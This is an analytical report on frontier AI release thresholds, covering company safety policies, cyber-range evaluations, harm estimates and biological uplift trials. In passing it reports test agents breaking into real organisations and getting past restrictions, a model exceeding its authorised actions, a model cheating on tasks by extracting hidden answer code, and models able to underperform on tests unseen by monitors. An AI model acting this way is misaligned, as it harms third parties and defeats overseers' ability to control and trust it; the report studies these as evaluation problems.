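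Supporters of voluntary review can reasonably see it as good news that Anthropic limited access to a dangerous model when neither the law nor its own written rules required it to. A company with careful leaders may not need a threshold, and a rule it wrote a year earlier might have prescribed the wrong safeguards for a model nobody had foreseen.

A supporter of legal thresholds can point out that Anthropic was free to decide otherwise. If it had given Mythos Preview to everyone, critics could have called the decision reckless, but they couldn't have shown that it broke the company's policy. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without safeguards, critics could have quoted OpenAI's own policy against the release. Rivals and customers could also predict roughly what OpenAI would do with such a model, but they had to wait for Anthropic's decision.

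That second argument is a good reason to write thresholds down but a weaker reason to pass a law, because OpenAI's rule was also voluntary. The comparison also doesn't prove that the rule caused OpenAI's response, since the company might have added the same safeguards without it. A law matters most for a company that has no written threshold and no wish to hold back, which describes neither of these companies. Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor under which any model that can complete the simulated attack within a fixed computing budget would need stronger safeguards. Both models would have met that condition in April, so both would have needed stronger safeguards regardless of their developers' own rules.

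### Incidents, pauses and a shelved release

During 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the systems of real organisations. These incidents are poor evidence about release thresholds, because they happened before the companies had to make any release decision. They do suggest that companies can't always police even their own tests. OpenAI traced one break-in to its agents only after the company they had attacked made it public. But OpenAI and Anthropic later published accounts of what had gone wrong, and OpenAI let outside investigators examine its case.

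OpenAI also slowed down, though this put it at some disadvantage. It paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and, by its own account in *Path to Astra*, held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In late September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models, after agents had again got past restrictions. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that OpenAI had shelved the public release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

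It is hard to say whether OpenAI paused in August to keep a commitment. Its framework requires a halt in development at the Critical level, and it had just said that it could not rule out that level for Astra, so the pause fits the rule. But the pause also followed the break-in, which could have prompted it without any rule. OpenAI didn't formally place Astra at Critical until 1 September, four days after the hold on its largest training run ended. It may well have specified adequate safeguards by then, but under its own rules the company decides whether they are adequate.

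OpenAI did more than its thresholds required when it shelved the release. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A tendency to exceed instructions is not among them, although it makes those capabilities more dangerous. Anthropic also did more than it had promised when it restricted Mythos Preview, and again when it delayed training its next model, as Amodei reported in November. Nine months earlier, it had dropped its pledge to pause. In April it added a sentence to its policy saying that it could still pause whenever it thought fit.

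These decisions are evidence that large AI companies sometimes put safety ahead of a launch. But this kind of restraint is the hardest for others to rely on, because the company chooses when to start and stop, and its competitors don't have to join in. A rival deciding whether to hold back its own model gets little assurance from a pause that could end the following week.

The known cases may also make companies look better than they should. Companies have good reason to announce a pause and little reason to announce that they saw a worrying result and went ahead. If a company had ten such results in a year, acted on four and announced only those four, observers would think it had acted every time. Outsiders can't estimate how often companies keep their limits without a list of all the worrying results, including those the companies didn't act on, and companies don't currently have to show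 such a list to anyone who could check it.

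## Whether dangerous cyber capability can be measured

A list of worrying results would help outsiders only if they could agree on which results are worrying. Agreement is most likely for cyberattacks, because an attack on a simulated network either reaches its goal or fails, and a second team can repeat the test. Much of the public evidence comes from one such network, or cyber range, built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

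### The 32-step attack

AISI calls the range "The Last Ones". It imitates a company's network, with about 20 machines across four subnetworks. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

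*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the 32 steps of the route into nine milestones. The model explores the network, exploits flaws, steals login details, uses them to move from one machine to the next, and takes a program apart to learn how it works. A fairly simple piece of software, called a harness, lets the model run commands and standard hacking tools, read the output and decide what to do next. When the record of the attempt grows too long, the harness condenses it so the model can continue.

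The simulated network is easier to attack than most real ones because it has no defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the same was true of well-defended ones. OpenAI's High level refers to reasonably well-defended targets, so completing the range doesn't by itself show that a model has reached High.

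### How often models complete it

The table combines AISI's results with those that Anterola and colleagues collected. A token is a piece of text about the length of a short word, and the full budget is 100 million tokens per attempt.

| Model | Released | Average steps | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7, with 10 million tokens | 0 of 10, with 10 million tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15, only five with the full budget |
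| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10, only five with the full budget |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | – | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 or 3 of 10 |

The two counts for Mythos Preview come from different versions of the model. After its first report, AISI received a newer checkpoint, a copy saved later in training, and published the results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts; the first version had never completed it. This second result makes a real improvement more likely. The change from three to six on the first range could by itself easily be luck. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 per cent, two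 sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time.

For GPT-5.5, Anterola and colleagues take the count of two successes from OpenAI's report on the model, while AISI reported three in May. AISI did not explain the difference. One extra success in ten could easily be due to chance, so neither figure supports a strong conclusion.

Anterola and colleagues list Mythos Preview with an average of 22 steps and six completions, but the average comes from the first version and the completions from the newer one. If both figures came from the same ten attempts, the four failures would have averaged only seven steps each. A shared threshold would therefore have to apply to a specific model version, and a developer would need to test again after substantial further training.

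### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also tracks progress with a larger set of short exercises, each testing a skill such as finding a flaw in a web application. It estimates how long each exercise would take a human expert, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. In a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. METR's tests of general software work imply a similar doubling time of about four months.

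These trends are approximate. Human experts have attempted only a little over a third of AISI's exercises, and the times for the rest are estimates. Only six exercises take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI allowed it only 2.5 million tokens per exercise, so the set can no longer be used to measure how much further its ability extends. When AISI left out one model at a time, the trend before Mythos still had a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so its direction is fairly secure, though its current speed is uncertain.

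How testers score an attempt can matter more than any of this. On its software tasks, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that gave away the expected answer. If METR counted those attempts as failures, the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours half the time. If it counted them as successes, the figure rose above 270 hours, far beyond the range where METR trusts its tests. Cheating is especially hard to classify in a cyber test, where finding an unintended way in may be the skill that worries people, so testers have to decide in advance which shortcuts count as successes.

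### Why OpenAI placed Astra at Critical

OpenAI did not use the 32-step range as evidence when it placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level in September. A model can reach that level by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test in which the model has to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was too high, because Astra could have learned about the old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used another it recalled from memory. OpenAI then built a version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

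OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, and asked it to break into them. They supervised the work for safety but gave no hints. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts later found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

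Irregular, an outside firm, reached a somewhat more cautious conclusion than OpenAI. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two accounts may be compatible, because OpenAI let Astra work for more than a day on one target with up to 64 copies helping it, and the two groups may use "hardened" differently.

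The finding therefore rests on expert judgement. OpenAI did not say in advance what score would place Astra at Critical, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" systems. OpenAI's conclusion seems sensible before a release, when wrongly ruling out Critical could do great damage. But another company with the same results could have reported High without clearly misreading the rule.

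### The floor that Anterola and colleagues propose

Anterola and colleagues propose a rule with several levels to leave less room for this. At the lowest level, a model needs stronger safeguards if its rate of completing the full 32-step range is distinguishable from zero with 100 million tokens per attempt. Testers must fix the harness and the number of attempts in advance. The higher levels cover finding unknown flaws without help and breaking into hardened targets from start to finish. The proposal treats these as separate abilities because a model can improve at one without improving equally at the other.

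The rule sets a token budget because models get further when they can work for longer. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails ten times at 100 million tokens might succeed at a billion. If the rule did not set a budget, a developer could choose a small one and report that its model had failed.

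At the prices AISI gives, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. This budget makes results comparable, but it isn't the most an attacker would spend, since a criminal group could easily afford ten times as much. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, recommends that testers first specify which attackers they have in mind, including the attackers' money, skills and available time. An authority could use such a profile to choose the budget, for instance by basing it on a gang willing to spend $5,000 on one target.

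The harness also needs to be held constant, for similar reasons. The best published success rate on the full set of 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, a public test based on real software flaws, was about 20 per cent. OpenAI reported 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 on a subset of the tasks, using its own harness. Because both the tasks and the harness differed, an outsider can't tell how much of the gap is due to the model.

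### What ten attempts can show

Anterola and colleagues base the rule on a confidence interval, a range of true success rates that fit the results reasonably well, so that the decision doesn't depend on one lucky attempt. They calculate the interval with the exact Clopper–Pearson method, and the rule applies when its lower end is above zero.

Requiring the lower end of the 95 per cent interval to be above zero does not prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result. A model whose true success rate is zero can never succeed, so a single success rules zero out. With one success in ten attempts, for example, the interval runs from about 0.0025 to 0.45. The rule is therefore the same as requiring at least one success, however many attempts the testers make.

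That may still be a reasonable rule, since a model that has completed the attack once has shown that it can. But the number of attempts then determines how strict the rule is. If a model has a true success rate p, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| True success rate | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts | 59 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
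| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 95% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% | almost 100% |

With ten attempts, a model that completes the attack one time in 20 has a 60 per cent chance of failing every time and escaping the rule. A developer that wanted to avoid extra safeguards would prefer as few attempts as possible, so it should not choose the number itself. Anterola and colleagues propose fixing the number in advance but do not say what it should be.

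They prefer this rule to one that requires a success rate above, say, 5 per cent, because they would have to justify that figure. Choosing the number of attempts is much the same decision, though less obviously so. With ten attempts, the rule catches most models that succeed 20 per cent of the time but misses most that succeed 5 per cent of the time.

The results also leave the completion rate very uncertain. Two successes in ten attempts give an interval from about 0.03 to 0.56, so GPT-5.5 might complete the attack once in 30 attempts or more than half the time. Even no successes in ten attempts is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.31. Anterola and colleagues list the rate as below 0.05 for each of the three models released between November 2025 and February 2026, none of which completed the attack, but ten or 15 failures are too few to establish that. Claude Opus 4.5 made only five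 attempts with the full budget, which is consistent with a rate as high as 0.52. Its true rate was almost certainly lower, since it averaged 11 of the 32 steps, but the number of completions alone doesn't show that.

To rule out a success rate of 5 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need to see 59 failures in a row, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. At $85 each, 59 attempts cost about $5,000. A newer model might cost several times as much to run, but that would still be a small expense for a company launching a frontier model.

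An authority could therefore reverse the burden of proof. Every frontier model would need the stronger safeguards unless its developer had shown, in 59 attempts under outside supervision, that its success rate was probably below 5 per cent. One success would end the exemption, so even a model with a true rate of 1 per cent would lose it 45 per cent of the time. Allowing one success with the same confidence would require 93 attempts, which would cost about $7,900 at the same price.

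The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the model is trying. More attempts don't help if they all fail for the same reason, such as a fault in the harness that stops every attempt at step 7. A model could also hold back on purpose. OpenAI found that when researchers instructed Astra to underperform in tests, it could do so without its monitors noticing. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". On this range, one success is good evidence that a model has the ability, but even a long run of failures is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

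### From a score to a sum of money

A regulator can't tell from a completion rate how much harm a model would do. Anterola and colleagues estimate that harm with the formula from the first section, which multiplies attempts, chance of success and harm per success. They start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world $500 billion a year, and divide that sum among ten kinds of attack. For each kind, they estimate how many extra attempts a model like Mythos Preview would cause if anyone could use it.

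One example is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock files and demand payment. Anterola and colleagues assume that without AI there are 50,000 attempts a year, of which half succeed at a cost of $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They assume that AI adds a tenth as many attempts, or 5,000, and that 60 per cent of these succeed, the rate Mythos Preview achieved on the range. That gives 3,000 more successes and $12 billion of added harm.

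| Kind of attack | Extra attempts a year | Success rate | Harm per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account theft through fake messages | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malicious software | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller companies | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
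| Ransomware, large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft and extortion, large companies | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Four kinds of highly advanced attack | about 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| **Total** | | | | **$67.9 billion** |

About 73 per cent of the total comes from the first four rows, which are mostly simple frauds and low-skill attacks. Results on the range don't affect those rows. If a model never completes the range, the ransomware and data-theft rows for large companies drop to zero, but the total is still $49.9 billion, compared with $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5, which completed the range in two of ten attempts.

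The calculation therefore gives little reason to treat the first completion as a turning point. If the limit were $1 billion a year, a model that never completed the attack would exceed it about fifty times over. Taken literally, the result suggests that companies should have withheld much weaker models from the public, many of which were already in wide use. More likely, some of the guesses are too high or $1 billion is too low a limit for a worldwide annual total. Anterola and colleagues say that their proposed floor does not depend on the dollar figures.

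### The 1.5 per cent target

They then multiply the added harm by a factor for the release condition. The factor is 1 for public access and 2 for downloadable weights, which doubles the total to $135.8 billion. With safety filters on a public model, the factor is between 0.45 and 0.60, depending on the kind of attacker, and the total falls to $39.3 billion. For vetted customers, the factor ranges from 0.001 for low-skill criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate companies, and the total is $0.32 billion. For internal use, the total is close to zero.

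Anterola and colleagues calculate how far a company would have to reduce exposure by dividing the limit by the harm under public access. With a limit of $1 billion and harm of $67.9 billion, the target is about 1.5 per cent. With a limit of $500 million, it would be about 0.74 per cent.

The factor is the product of four quantities, plus leakage by other routes such as theft. The four are the share of attackers who get access, how much of the model's ability they keep, how fast they can use it, and how often monitoring misses them. Suppose a fifth of criminals obtain an account, keep 90 per cent of the ability, work at half speed and escape detection 30 per cent of the time. Multiplying these gives 2.7 per cent, and 0.1 per cent of leakage brings the factor to 2.8 per cent. The company would have blocked more than 97 per cent of the exposure, but the remainder would still be almost twice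 the target.

This is probably the most useful part of the calculation because it turns "vetted access" into claims that someone can check. An auditor could measure how many false identities pass the vetting or how often monitoring misses an attack, but companies would first have to give the auditor the data.

### Which numbers are guesses

Anterola and colleagues say they chose most of the inputs themselves to illustrate the method. The $500 billion starting figure comes from an outside source, but its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figure also includes what companies spend on defence. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totalled only $16.6 billion, a lower limit because many victims never report the crime.

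The rest has less support. They chose the number of attempts, success rates and losses for the ten kinds of attack so that the total would be $500 billion. They also estimated the extra attempts and all the release factors. The 60 per cent success rate came from the range, but that network had no defenders. They got 8.4 per cent when they instead multiplied researchers' estimates of the success rate at each stage of a ransomware attack on smaller companies. Using that figure would reduce the added harm from attacks on large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

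Some of the assumptions make the total too low. The table includes only extra attempts, so it leaves out any help the model gives existing criminals. If the 50,000 existing ransomware attempts on large companies also succeeded 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, the total would rise by $20 billion. The calculation also assumes that attempts grow by at most a fifth, but an AI system working without human help could launch far more attacks than that.

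The conclusion about public access would hold despite fairly large errors in the estimates. The total would fall below $1 billion only if the numbers of extra attempts were about 68 times too high, or 14 times too high if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year. The conclusion about vetted customers is much less secure. Anterola and colleagues assume a factor of 0.009 for the gangs that attack large companies. If it were 0.05, the total would rise from $0.32 billion to slightly over $1 billion, and vetted access would exceed the limit too. Nobody has published measurements that show which figure is closer.

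### Defence, and the size of a single attack

The calculation sets the benefits to defenders at zero, although a model that finds flaws for criminals can also find them for the companies that need to fix them, and can help filter out fraudulent messages. Anterola and colleagues left these benefits out because they have not yet built a matching model of defence, which they call necessary work. They do estimate that if defenders cancelled out half of the harm in the first four rows of the table, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. Cancelling all of that harm would leave about $18.25 billion, almost all of it from attacks on large companies.

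This shows that the total stays high if better defences stop only the simpler attacks, but not that releasing the model would do more harm than good, since defenders might also use it to protect large companies. The calculation also can't represent the benefit of giving defenders the model before the public gets it, because it uses a fixed factor for each release condition.

The $1 billion limit comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to damage from a single incident, while the calculation adds up a year of incidents worldwide. Most of the $67.9 billion comes from small losses. The first row alone contains about 1.9 million successful account thefts at $10,000 each, none of them a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough comparison.

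The same calculation can make a model like Mythos Preview look about 68 times too dangerous for public release if the limit applies to a year of crime, or hardly dangerous at all if it applies to one disaster. Only two kinds of attack in the calculation, disruption of critical infrastructure and attacks on a whole country, cause an average of $1 billion or more in damage per success. With the paper's inputs, the model would cause about 0.0026 such events a year, or roughly one every 380 years. Those inputs are guesses too, and some ransomware attacks would cost far more than the average. A legislature would have to choose between the two limits before anyone could apply a risk threshold to a cyber model.

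### Where the floor would still matter

The lowest level of the proposed floor is best suited to showing, without any estimate of harm, that a model has the ability. This level is probably too low to separate the newest frontier models from each other. On Irregular's own, shorter simulations of network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94 per cent of the time and Astra every time. AISI is building ranges with active defenders, which would be more informative about such models and could support a higher level.

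The floor would be more useful for models that are catching up, especially open models, whose weights can be downloaded. In July 2026, AISI reported that GLM-5.2, the best open model on its cyber tests, got about as far on the range as Claude Opus 4.5 had, and that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the closed ones. Closed models first completed the attack in April, so if the same gap held, an open model would complete it between August and November. AISI warns that open models may not match the April jump in capability so quickly.

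Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so the test has to come before publication. Making 59 attempts would cost about $2,700 at the price AISI estimated for GLM-5.2.

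## Whether dangerous biological capability can be measured

A complete test of a biological attack would require someone to make a dangerous organism and release it, so testers can't repeat one safely the way they can run a cyberattack 59 times on a simulated network. Researchers instead test parts of the work separately, usually with harmless substitutes, and infer what would happen if someone put the parts together.

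Knowledge also helps an attacker less in biology than in cybersecurity. A model on a cyber range can carry out an attack by writing commands, but in a laboratory someone still has to obtain materials and equipment and do the work by hand. That work takes skills people learn mostly by practice, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Biologists call this tacit knowledge, and they disagree about how much of it a model can replace.

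Anterola and colleagues put the rate of successful, sophisticated biological attacks in modern times at effectively zero, so past attacks offer little guidance. At least some records exist for each term in their expected-harm formula when it is applied to cybercrime, but for biology, experts have to estimate every term, and nobody can check the estimates against real events.

### A chain of stages

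Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages: planning, obtaining materials, enhancing the organism, preparing it for use, delivering it, and evading controls such as screening and disease surveillance. They multiply the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier stages, to get the chance of completing the whole attack. The table illustrates this with four stages and invented numbers.

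| Stage | No AI | AI helps with planning | AI helps with laboratory work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Obtaining materials | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Laboratory work | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Delivery | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Whole attack** | **1 in 2,500** | **1 in 1,250** | **1 in 500** |

Doubling the chance of success at planning doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but 1,249 out of 1,250 attempts still fail because the laboratory work and delivery remain hard. Perfect planning would multiply the overall chance by only 2.5, while perfect laboratory work would multiply it by 20.

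A small chance of success can still matter if the harm is large enough. If ten groups tried each year and each success killed a million people, the rise in the chance of success from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 1,250 would add 4,000 expected deaths a year. The hard stages are therefore a good reason to think that most attempts would fail, but a weaker reason to ignore help with the easy stages.

The simple product is too low when an attacker has more than one way through a stage. Suppose an attacker can try all of three independent ways to obtain materials, with chances of success of 20, 10 and 10 per cent. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 35 per cent. Counting only the best route would put the chance of the whole attack at little more than half its true value. Anterola and colleagues think obtaining materials and delivery both work this way, but accept that experts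 have not settled the point.

Experts can also go wrong by estimating each stage without accounting for the others. Suppose 5 per cent of would-be attackers could do the laboratory work and 10 per cent could manage delivery. If the two skills were unrelated, 0.5 per cent could do both. But people who succeed in the laboratory are probably more capable generally, and if half of them could also manage delivery, 2.5 per cent could do both.

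The physical stages may become easier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews experiments in which a language model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed successfully, and others in which a robotic system grew cells about as well as people do. Such equipment replaces some manual skill with information, which models are good at providing. Nobody has published a demonstration of a complete attack by these means.

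### Knowledge tests and expert probing

Developers rely mainly on three kinds of evidence: automated tests, probing by experts, and trials that compare people who have a model with people who don't. Zhang lists all three in the work on attacker profiles.

The best-known automated test in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in laboratory work. According to Chan and colleagues, the leading model in the original study scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists answering questions in their own specialties scored 22.1 per cent. Anterola and colleagues report a score of about 52 per cent for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 still uses the test for CB-1, the company's threshold for known weapons.

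When models knew less than experts, a company could reasonably cite low scores on such tests to argue that its model would add little to what a determined person could find elsewhere. A company whose model beats the experts can't argue this, but the high score doesn't show that a novice could do the work with its help. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong.

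In expert probing, specialists question a model at length and judge how much it would help them. They may find dangerous answers that fixed tests would miss. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, reports that at least a dozen experts gave the model a median score of 2 on a scale that goes up to 4. They thought it saved meaningful time but did not consistently produce new insights. However, nobody has worked out how much a score of 2 changes the chance of an attack, and other experts might have given a different score.

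Trials with people come closer to measuring uplift because they have a comparison group. Most take place at a computer. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI trial with 100 participants and a RAND exercise, both with early models, and neither found a statistically significant benefit over the internet alone. The more recent *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026; a different Zhang, at the data company Scale AI) found a large benefit. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

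The models on their own often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not making full use of them. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But participants only had to give correct answers on a screen, so the tasks did not test whether people can use such answers at a laboratory bench.

### The laboratory trial

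*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reported the largest public test of that question. The nonprofit Active Site ran the test over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund it and had a representative on its advisory board but no authority over the design.

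The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models. Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions for five tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

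The main outcome was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) did so.

The AI group did better on some lesser measures. In that group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

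Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 85 per cent that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than one they had planned in advance.

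### What the main result can exclude

With only nine completions in total, one more in the AI group would have made the two rates almost identical, so the slightly lower rate for AI is not evidence that AI hindered people. The ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

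Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with this completion rate would have detected the effect only 36 per cent of the time, rising to 73 per cent if AI had tripled the odds. By a standard calculation, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent would require about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

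The trial does rule out the high success rates many people expected. With four successes in 77, the true rate for novices using these models is unlikely to be above about 13 per cent. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters, including 30 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, to predict the result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

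| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The median forecast for the AI group was therefore about five times too high. But forecasters expected AI to raise the rate by a factor of 2.25, and the trial can't rule that out. The factor matters because expected harm doubles when a small chance of success doubles.

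Sixty-five forecasters answered a second survey after learning the trial's result. Their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak caused by people in 2028, accidentally or deliberately, fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. This seems a sensible response to a trial that was mildly reassuring but not very precise.

The trial also tested only some of the steps an attack would require. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. These conditions probably made success easier. However, participants may have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. Both groups named YouTube as their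 most helpful resource.

Some of the failures came from the models, which often suggested wrong sequences and materials in the DNA task. These were errors of information, not manual skill, and newer models may make fewer of them. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that people exaggerate the tacit-knowledge barrier, since current models can accurately guide a user through making a live, disease-causing virus. Accurate guidance makes success more likely, but only another trial could show how often novices would succeed with it.

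### Trials with newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected a modest change. Their median forecast was that 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. If a repeat found that 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak would rise to 0.7 per cent.

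The largest recent study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026), used written plans to test an Amazon model before its release. The researchers recruited 527 non-experts to plan imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used the model from the start, some used only an internet search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Sixty-seven experts rated the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

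Gupta and colleagues decided in advance to count uplift as material only if the model improved both new and revised plans, and the improvement was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale. The model gave no material uplift in biology. It did for radiological weapons, and Amazon added safeguards and repeated the test before releasing the model more widely.

The result is less reassuring than it sounds because the rule counted only increases of at least a tenth of the scale. Experts rated the chance that a plan would cause mass casualties from 0 to 100 per cent, so the model would have had to raise that chance by ten points. For biological plans written with the model, the lowest average the expert panels gave was 2.6 per cent. An increase from 1.3 to 2.6 per cent would have doubled the chance but would not have counted. The experts were also guessing whether the plans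 would work, since nobody could carry them out.

Trials with trained biologists are rarer and smaller. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, of seven companies, with a trial comparing people with and without a model, in groups of eight to ten. Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's expert trials, participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without a model. For Opus 4.5, the ratio was 1.97, just under the warning level of two that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5.

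Anthropic published these ratios without confidence intervals, and with small groups the differences between them may be due to chance. The newer model may also have detected the test and deliberately underperformed. In Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed Anthropic's biological risk finding for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, asked the company to run larger trials with people and commission independent risk assessments.

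These studies don't give a single figure for uplift because they measure different things in different people. The factor was 4.16 for answers on a screen, 1.97 for experts' written protocols and 1.4 for laboratory tasks. Chan and colleagues recommend that future studies report planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from mistakes separately for each level of expertise, which would also provide the separate numbers needed for the chain of stages.

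### Safeguards without proof

Companies have to decide on safeguards before such studies exist. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their biological safeguards as a precaution in 2025 because they could no longer show that their models were below the threshold. In the work on attacker profiles, Zhang quotes Anthropic's February 2026 warning that clearly ruling out that its models have reached the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible".

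To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model adds $5 billion of expected harm a year, and a 90 per cent chance that it adds none. Safeguards that prevent 80 per cent of the harm are worth $400 million a year on average. If they cost $50 million, including the cost of inconveniencing customers, the company should apply them even though the model is probably harmless.

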